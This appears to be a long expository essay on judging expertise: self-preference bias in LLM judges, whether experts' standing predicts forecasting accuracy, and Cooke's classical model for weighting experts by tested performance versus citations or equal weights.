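Some apparent self-preference is only poor judgment. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and so sometimes votes for its own mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often as for its own answer, authorship does not explain its vote.

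In one reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being better than the alternative. It gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher, so it showed no self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. But even after accounting for uncertainty, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on one set of general instructions.

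Uncertainty could explain some of the medical results. A judge that ranked answers at random would give each one an average rank of 4.5. The other judges gave Qwen 3.8 27B's answers an average rank of 7.0, so if a model that weak guessed on even a few questions, it would appear to prefer its own answers. Guessing can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the other judges ranked 4.7 on average. Pure guessing would produce a self-preference of about 0.2 places, but the actual figure was 2.94.

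### Labels without style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the traces of style that remain after blinding. Ten models were given a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose 20 sentences that would work well together, and did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. No model had written any of the sentences, so none could recognise its own phrasing.

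When authorship was hidden, the ten models scored their own selections 0.181 points higher than others', after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. But two of the judges had given nearly the same score to everything. Without them, the difference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

An analysis of all ten judges that let self-preference vary between them also found no significant average effect, so the exclusion is less of a concern. But it did find large differences between judges. Some may have favoured their own selections and others marked them down, so the result suggests only that there was no *general* self-preference.

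Chae and colleagues then added labels. For each judge, they paired 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had scored almost equally. They showed the judge every selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as the work of "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own than when labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six of them scored selections higher under that label than they had blind, and lower than they had blind under the other.

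The effect also appeared with full-length texts. The models wrote 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 then rewrote in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

### How both results can hold

When the names were hidden, self-preference persisted in the medical study but disappeared in the story study. These results are compatible if authorship can affect a verdict both through the text and through the label.

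The medical answers were complete texts, so blinding removed the models' names but left their wording, layout and reasoning. In the story study, every selection came from the same 200 sentences, so hiding the label removed nearly everything that could identify the author. A simple program could still guess which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but the judges as a group didn't reward the remaining patterns that identified the model.

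The labels also differed. "Your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own. The medical study used model names, which a judge has to connect with itself, and included seven rivals' names at the same time, each with its own reputation. This may be why labels had a clear effect in one study and a slight opposite effect in the other. Ranking the medical answers again with "your own answer" in place of the judge's model name would test this explanation.

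Blinding is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and removes the influence of the label. It matters most when a model reviews its own draft in the same conversation, where the context shows who wrote it. Moving the draft to a new conversation hides the authorship, though the style stays the same.

Removing a name doesn't always hide the author. Before their audit, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, without internet access, could name the real authors of six of the ten *PNAS* papers because earlier versions or press coverage had entered its training data. They had to alter titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the work. Human reviewers also often recognise a senior author's work when the name is removed.

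When the text itself leads judges to prefer their own answers, an organiser can use judges that have no answer in the competition, preferably from other companies. Judges in the medical study ranked the two answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did, though this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. A mixed panel also reduces the effect of self-preference on the final ranking. With all eight judges weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference of 2.94 places improved its average place by only 0.37.

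Averaging a panel's rankings doesn't remove a preference that its members share. Across the eight medical judges, an answer twice as long as another ranked about 1.3 places higher, even after adjusting for which model wrote it. Some of the extra length may have been useful detail.

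## Whether experts' standing predicts their accuracy

A reviewer who gives a paper from Harvard the benefit of the doubt assumes that people with high standing are right more often. Organisers of expert panels assume the same when they invite the most senior or most cited people in a field. Researchers can test this assumption by asking experts to answer factual questions or forecast near-term events, then comparing each expert's errors with their standing.

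### Peer ratings in six workshops

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) compared what 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand thought of each other with how well they answered such questions. The participants worked in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology, and had from zero to 50 years of relevant experience. After each person briefly described their training, experience and current job, everyone privately rated themselves and the others from 0 to 10 on how well they would do in the test. A person's standing was the average rating from the others.

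Participants in each workshop answered five to ten questions based on sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. For each question, they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. They then saw and discussed the whole group's answers, and answered again in private.

Burgman and colleagues measured accuracy by the best guesses. Because the questions used different units, they rescaled the answers to each one, together with the true value, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The error on a question was then

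error = | log₁₀ [ (1 + guess) / (1 + truth) ] |

and each person's score was their average error. If the truth is at 0 and the guess is halfway up the scale, the error is log₁₀(1.5), or 0.18. The largest possible error is log₁₀(2), or about 0.30.

The participants largely agreed about who would do well. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings correlated at 0.85, and they matched closely even in workshops where most people were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. Both ratings probably reflect each person's CV, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In all six workshops, people with more years of experience got higher ratings.

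The table shows how standing correlated with error. A negative number means that higher-rated people made smaller errors. The last column gives the smallest correlation, in either direction, that would be statistically significant in a group of that size.

| Workshop | People | Before discussion | After discussion | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
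| 2, biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| 3, frog biology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 | 0.55 |
| 4, public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| 5, risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| 6, weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 | 0.53 |

None of the twelve correlations is significant, though the one for workshop 5 after discussion misses the threshold by 0.003. Burgman and colleagues conclude that peer status can't be used to identify the accurate members of a group, and that testing people is the only way to find them.

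However, groups of 13 to 25 people are large enough to detect only strong relations, and nine of the twelve correlations favour people with higher standing. Pooling the six workshops, with larger groups weighted more heavily, gives a correlation of about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after it, both with a 95% interval from about −0.37 to 0.01. The results are therefore compatible both with no relation and with a modest tendency for people with higher standing to be more accurate.

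A modest correlation between standing and accuracy would help little in choosing one expert. If the correlation were 0.19 and scores were normally distributed, the higher-rated of two people would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. The true correlation could be somewhat stronger, because a score based on five to ten questions depends partly on luck. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.27 would appear as 0.19.

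The group's average answer was a safer choice than the answer of its best-regarded member. It was about as accurate or more accurate in every workshop except the fifth, where the best-regarded member was slightly ahead. But this comparison favours the group, because it uses the member's answers from before the discussion and the group's answers from after it, and accuracy improved with discussion in all six workshops.

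### Forecasting an experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had a larger sample. They found academics, mostly economists and psychologists, through behavioural science conferences and collected complete forecasts from 208 of them. With that many people, even a correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant.

The academics forecast how hard people would work in an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers did the same simple task under 18 treatments, whose instructions differed by about a paragraph. Some treatments offered money, while others used motivators such as a comparison with other workers. The academics saw the results of three treatments and forecast the average effort in the other 15.

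Full professors' forecasts were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors', and academics with more Google Scholar citations tended to do worse. Academics who had published on a treatment's topic, or who had experience with the website that supplied the workers, were no more accurate than the others. A separate group of 147 PhD students did at least as well as the academics.

DellaVigna and Pope also asked the academics to predict how accurate various groups would be. The academics wrongly expected highly cited colleagues to do significantly better than others, and PhD students to do worse. An organiser who asked these academics whom to consult would probably have got poor advice.

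Accuracy on one treatment predicted accuracy on the others better than standing did. DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from undergraduates, MBA students and online workers. Among these non-experts, a person whose forecast for one simple payment treatment was 100 points closer to the truth was on average 30 points closer on the other treatments. Among the academics, the difference was only 9 points, so even a direct test of accuracy was much less useful for telling them apart.

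Averaging forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing forecasters by their standing. The typical academic's forecast was off by 8% of the average effort score, while the average of all 208 forecasts was off by 5% and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Even the average of five academics' forecasts was much more accurate than a single forecast.

All 15 forecasts concerned one task, and an economist's citations may reflect skill in theory or study design, which this test didn't measure. The results show only that citations were a poor predictor of accuracy in forecasting this experiment.

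### Where expertise helps

The same experiment shows that expertise can matter. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the academics at forecasting the amount of effort, MBA students were significantly less accurate, and online workers were much worse. But all three groups were as good as the academics at ranking the treatments. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the academics' average.

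Non-experts, especially online workers, were more likely to misjudge the general level of effort, which raises the error on every treatment without changing how the treatments rank. An employer who wants to know which of 15 incentives works best needs only the ranking, but one who has to budget for the extra output also needs the amounts, and so has more reason to ask an academic.

Experience improves judgment most reliably when people quickly learn whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, whose predictions carry their names and can be checked against the weather within days. An ecologist who estimates the risk from an invasive weed may wait years to learn whether the estimate was right, or never find out. In such a field, people can gain decades of experience and a strong reputation while rarely having their errors corrected.

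Some basic qualification may still be useful. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people to forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. They could later check 13 of them. They adjusted each participant's ranges so that they should contain the true value 80% of the time, and measured calibration by how often the ranges actually contained it.

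The 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not. The medians differed by 15 percentage points, or two of the 13 events. But the number of publications made no difference, and neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy. The published participants' advantage could also be due to chance, because Hemming and colleagues compared at least eight traits on three measures.

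Participants also nominated people they considered experts. Only 13 of these nominees took part, too few for a firm comparison, but the most accurate and best-calibrated participants had joined the study in other ways.

Men received 85 nominations and women received 37. Yet the men who took part were more overconfident than the women. Their ranges contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women's ranges, which were slightly wider. Hemming and colleagues did not know how many men and women work in the field, so the nominations don't establish a bias.

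Specific skills may be more informative than seniority. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, to estimate, for each of 25 published findings from social and behavioural science, the chance that repeating the study would confirm it. Their average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the findings.

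Few background traits predicted who did best, but knowledge of statistics did to some extent. Scores on a short statistics quiz correlated with forecast error at −0.36 before discussion (not significant) and −0.52 after (significant). Both figures are rough because there were so few participants.

Wintle and colleagues also found that more accurate participants referred more often to the reputation of a field, journal or author when explaining their estimates, so reputation may have helped them. One participant, for example, described the literature on priming (how subtle cues affect behaviour) as "particularly suspect". This result comes from an exploratory search through many kinds of reasons, so it needs a separate test. But it is plausible, because a field's track record is fair evidence about its next finding.

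### What selection hides

Most of these comparisons involve people who were already qualified enough to be invited, which can hide a relation that holds in the wider population. Suppose the correlation between standing and accuracy is r among everyone with some interest in a subject. An organiser then invites only people with high standing, so that the spread of standing within the panel is a fraction u of the spread in the population. If accuracy rises steadily with standing and the scatter around that trend is the same at every level, the correlation within the panel is

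r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.3, the result is 0.15 / √0.7725, or 0.17. A study of 20 panel members would usually miss a correlation that small, even though standing is a useful guide in the population.

Burgman and colleagues saw a similar effect in two workshops, where people's qualifications had almost no correlation with their peers' ratings of them. The researchers attribute this to everyone there having postgraduate qualifications.

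Selection doesn't explain all the weak results. Workshop 2 included people with anywhere from 0 to 270 publications, yet its higher-rated members showed no clear advantage. The PhD students in DellaVigna and Pope's study did as well as academics with far more citations. One possible explanation is that accuracy rises with basic training and then levels off, so further standing adds little.

The way a panel is selected can also create a misleading relation between fame and accuracy. If an organiser admits people who are either famous or proven forecasters, every member who is not famous will be a proven forecaster, but some of the famous members will not be. The famous members will then be less accurate on average than the others, even if fame and accuracy are unrelated outside the panel.

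How well standing predicts accuracy depends on whom an organiser is choosing between. The correlation across the whole population applies when the choice is between a marine biologist and a randomly chosen member of the public, while the weaker correlation among qualified people applies when it is between two marine biologists.

### A panel of prominent AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute deliberately selects experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) by their standing. It has surveyed the panel every month since June 2025 about the abilities, use and effects of AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain that they want the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult.

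Standing is a sensible criterion for choosing a panel meant to show what well-known experts believe, even if it doesn't predict accuracy. A government that listens to such experts has reason to learn their views, and precise forecasts are more useful for this than press quotations. But a reader who treats the panel's median forecast as the best available estimate is also assuming that the experts are accurate.

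Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of candidates from four groups. The table shows the main ways people got onto each list, how many were on it after later additions, and how many of them had completed at least one survey.

| Group | Main ways onto the list | People listed | Completed a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Being among the most cited AI authors of one's age group, or writing a top-rated conference paper | 719 | 61 |
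| Economists | Being a top-cited author on AI and technology, sitting on an established panel of US economists, or attending a conference on AI | 773 | 66 |
| Industry | Contributing to a leading AI model, or working at an AI company that has raised a lot of money | 1,640 | 57 |
| Policy | Doing research at a leading AI policy institution | 881 | 96 |

LEAP also invited people named in *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. Invited experts could recommend others, which added 172 invitations. Anyone recommended had to qualify through another route or have more than 1,000 academic citations (more than 300 for PhD students and postgraduate researchers). These rules excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled.

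About 7% of the people on the four lists had completed a survey. Those who respond may differ from those who don't, so Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to respondents from groups that were underrepresented compared with the original lists, which left their main conclusions unchanged. The weighting makes the results more representative of prominent experts, but it can't correct for any difference in accuracy between prominent experts and others.

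LEAP is also designed to measure accuracy. Its questions come with detailed rules for deciding the outcome, and panelists earn more if their forecasts are accurate. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions.

Comparing the four groups of experts may reveal little, because their forecasts are so similar that their accuracy will be similar too. Comparing panelists who have many citations with those who have few would test standing more directly. But among the computer scientists, whom LEAP recruited partly for their citations, citation counts may vary too little to show much.

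### Forecasting the panel's own opinion

Some LEAP questions have experts forecast opinions. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asks what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what has happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would come closest to reality.

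*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) objects that the experts forecast a share of votes, which the report presented as a probability. The two can differ widely. Suppose one expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of panelists to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%. Another expert, who is certain that progress will be moderate, would also answer 24% if they expected that share of panelists to call it rapid anyway.

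The institute corrected its wording and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't show what each respondent meant, and at least one has said they misread the question. The institute defends the format because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but it can count the panelists' votes and score the forecasts against them.

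A question from spring 2026 avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities by asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. LEAP defines such intelligence roughly as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert answered 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

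Both questions reward people for predicting the opinions of a panel selected for its prominence. If the panel is wrong about AI, an expert who shares its error will score better than one who doesn't.

### Early checks on LEAP's forecasts

Other LEAP forecasts can be compared with events. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score that any AI model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

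The miss is smaller in absolute terms. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that this section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would be about two problems.

In April and May 2026, panelists forecast results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. METR defines length as the time a human expert would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the best model's result was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left in the year, all three medians were probably too low.

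Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts of about 90% for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, when the record was 72%. The actual best score was about 80%.

These checks use each group's median forecast, so they show roughly how well the panel did as a whole. To find out whether its most prominent members did better than the rest, researchers would have to score each member over many questions.

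### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The same institute had earlier run a broader test of expertise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports "overall performance parity" between specialists and superforecasters.

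The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. DellaVigna and Pope's study similarly found a large gap between experts and the online public but little difference among people with relevant skills.

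Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules tend to do well on these. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

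Specialists and superforecasters tied overall, but not in every subject. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
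| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists did so less. Rapid improvement in language models affected all four outcomes, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, the ratios between the two columns would multiply to odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' forecasts. The actual evidence for the specialists is much weaker than that.

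The specialists forecast climate technology less accurately than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

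In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. People who choose to work on a technology may be more optimistic about it, which would have made the AI specialists' forecasts more accurate and the climate specialists' less accurate. The AI specialists may also have known something that the superforecasters didn't, and there were too few questions to distinguish the two explanations. The tournament's comparison concerns specialist knowledge in general, so it doesn't show whether eminent specialists forecast better than obscure ones.

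Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks that humanity faces by 2100, so listening only to the most accurate forecasters would probably have changed the group's estimates very little. The institute had hoped that the short-term results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

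## Weighting experts by citations or by tested performance

Standing is a weak guide to accuracy among qualified experts, so an organiser who wants to weight some more heavily than others may do better to test them. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. It weights each expert by how well they answer questions in their own field to which the organiser already knows the answers. Organisers have used it to estimate the effects of nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

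### From ranges to weights

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the procedure, in which experts answer each question with three numbers, called quantiles. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second (the median) and a 95% chance of being below the third. The numbers divide the scale into four intervals, to which the expert assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

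The panel answers test questions with known answers, in the same format as the questions the organiser cares about. The known answers might come from a report that is about to be published. The test measures how well experts judge their own uncertainty, so they aren't expected to know the exact figures. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions, while Hanea and Nane advise at least 15.

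The analyst then counts the share of true answers that fell into each of an expert's four intervals, s₁ to s₄, and compares these shares with the stated probabilities. With M questions, the discrepancy is

D = 2M × [ s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05) ]

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. D is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The *calibration score* is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score below 0.05 suggests that the expert's stated probabilities are wrong.

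An expert could be well calibrated but so vague that the answers are useless. The *information score* therefore rewards concentrated estimates. If the four intervals cover fractions w₁ to w₄ of the whole scale, the score for one question is

I = 0.05 ln(0.05/w₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/w₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/w₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/w₄)

On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over all questions.

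An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Software chooses the cut-off by scoring each possible combination of experts as if it were one more expert and finding the highest product. The rule is designed so that, in the long run, experts get the best score by stating what they believe. Calibration usually matters more than information because it can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information scores in the studies before 2006 ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81.

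### Three engineers and a dam

In the earlier example, three engineers put the chance that a dam will fail at 10, 20 and 60%. Suppose they based these figures on estimates of the highest flood in the next 50 years, and each also answered ten questions with known answers about other rivers. Their information scores equal those for ranges 10, 20 and 40 points wide in the middle of a scale from 0 to 100.

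| Engineer | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (10%) | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Second (20%) | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Third (60%) | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

For the third engineer, D is 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)], or 0.89. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time. No one can score higher on ten questions, because 5% of ten is not a whole number.

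The first engineer's ranges should have missed one answer in ten but missed six. If the cut-off excludes this engineer, the other two get almost equal weights, since the third is better calibrated and the second more precise. The panel's estimate is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%, compared with 30% when all three engineers are weighted equally.

The method averages the experts' probabilities rather than their quantiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows why, using an example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a distribution that covers both ranges.

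The second engineer's lower calibration score may mean very little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions, except that four of one expert's medians were exactly right. When a median equals the true value, the scoring method counts the true value as falling in the interval below the median, so the expert with four exact medians scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05. But the weights are proportional to those scores, so the expert with four exact medians would get less than half the other's weight.

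The p-value also assumes the questions are independent. An engineer who misjudges one unusually wet year could miss five questions about it and look much worse than a single mistake deserves. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for dependent questions.

### Citations and test scores on seven panels

Writing good test questions takes time, while citation counts are already in databases. In *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008) examined whether citations could be used to weight experts instead. They used a 1990s study in which the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked experts about the consequences of nuclear accidents, such as how a radioactive plume would spread. Seven of the study's panels, with four to eight experts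 each, had also answered questions with known answers.

An expert's citation weight was proportional to the number of papers citing the expert that other panelists had written. A paper counted once even if it cited several of the expert's works, but twice if two other panelists had written it together. Self-citations, which usually outnumbered the rest, did not count. Counting only citations within the panel made the researchers less likely to confuse an expert with someone of the same name.

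Citation weights can be very uneven. On the panel that studied how plumes disperse, one expert had 40 of the 62 citations, another had 18, three shared the remaining four, and three had none.

The researchers then scored each combined estimate on the known-answer questions. The table gives the calibration score before the slash and the product of calibration and information after it.

| Panel | Citation weights | Performance weights | Equal weights |
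|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.002 / 0.0005 | 0.389 / 0.169 | 0.092 / 0.015 |
| Radiation dose inside the body | 0.071 / 0.043 | 0.832 / 0.644 | 0.113 / 0.058 |
| Food chain, soil and plants | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ / 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ / 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Food chain, animals | 0.557 / 0.285 | 0.757 / 0.840 | 0.557 / 0.199 |
| Wet deposition | 0.125 / 0.089 | 0.256 / 0.103 | 0.003 / 0.002 |
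| Dry deposition | 0.399 / 0.061 | 0.659 / 0.118 | 0.002 / 0.0003 |
| Dispersion | 0.355 / 0.124 | 0.859 / 0.382 | 0.259 / 0.064 |

Performance weights had the highest calibration and product on every panel. Cooke and colleagues write that citation weights beat equal weights on four of the seven panels, but the products in their table show five. They may have left out the soil and plant panel, where all three combinations failed badly and citation weights were ahead only on information. If citation weights were no better than equal weights, they would still win at least five of seven panels 23% of the time.

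Citation weights did much better than equal weights on the two deposition panels, which estimated how much radioactive material would reach the ground. On the early health panel they did much worse, with a calibration score of 0.002 compared with 0.092 for equal weights. No expert on that panel scored above 0.0004, so the equal-weight combination was far better calibrated than any of them. When several overconfident experts disagree, averaging their distributions produces a wider range, which is more likely to contain the truth. Giving three experts 87% of the citation weight probably lost much of this benefit.

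An organiser might instead use citations only to decide whom to invite. Cooke and colleagues tested this on four panels by removing every expert whom no other panelist had cited. On the early health panel, this removed only the expert with the highest product of calibration and information. Calibration then fell from 0.389 to 0.021 for the performance-weighted estimate and from 0.092 to 0.035 for the equal-weight estimate.

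The effects on the other panels were mixed. On the wet deposition panel, removing three uncited experts raised the calibration of equal weights from 0.003 to 0.050 but lowered that of performance weights from 0.256 to 0.170. On the dispersion panel, equal weights got worse and performance weights stayed the same. On the dry deposition panel, neither changed. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their data don't support using citations to nominate experts.

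### Testing the weights on new questions

The comparison with performance weights was unfair to citation weights, because the researchers scored the performance weights on the same questions they had used to set them. The software had also chosen the cut-off that maximised the product shown in the table. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to a larger collection of 45 studies, in which performance weights beat equal weights 44 times. Only the comparison between citation weights and equal weights avoids this problem, because neither used the answers to the questions.

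Luck alone can produce a large apparent advantage. Suppose eight experts are all perfectly calibrated and answer enough questions that chance spreads their scores evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of the eight scores will average 8/9, or about 0.89. On new questions, the same expert's expected score is 0.5.

Researchers usually test expert weights by cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the questions with known answers and scoring them on the rest. Testing them on the questions the panel was convened to address would be better, but those answers often take decades or never arrive.

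*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews early tests of whether performance weights predict better than equal weights, which gave conflicting results. In 2008, Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not across 40.

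Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. Weights based on this record are equal, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's. The combined forecast for the removed toss is then 68% heads, although the coin landed tails. In general, removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question.

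The bias is real, but it arises from a weakness in the weights themselves, which a single question can change substantially. In one panel with eight experts and 23 questions, removing one question could move the leading expert's weight from 77% to as little as 41% or as much as 100%.

Later analyses held out several questions at once for testing. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of splitting the questions in 62 studies, and performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 45 of them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi analyzed 49 studies conducted after 2006, using about 80% of the questions in each to set the weights and the rest to test them. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for testing. Performance weights had the higher product in 42 of the 49 studies, which would be very unlikely if the two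 methods were equally good.

Performance weights had the advantage because they gave much narrower distributions. Their average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster averages about 0.5, so neither score suggests severe overconfidence, but it could easily go undetected in test sets this small. A combination whose 90% range misses one of two answers still scores 0.19, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

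Cross-validation also tests the weighting method, not the particular weights a study ends up using. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 questions, eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 splits. For seven of those eight, the weight was zero in some splits and 100% in others. The study's final weights, based on all 16 questions, were one of many possible results.

### The case for equal weights

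The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe are prominent critics of performance weights. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they argue that ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Equal weights avoid this problem because they don't require an estimate of each expert's calibration.

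Larger differences are easier to detect. Cooke simulated an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With five questions, this expert had a 24% chance of scoring higher than a perfectly calibrated one. With ten, the chance fell to 14%. Ten questions are therefore often enough to identify a badly overconfident expert, but not to rank two good ones reliably.

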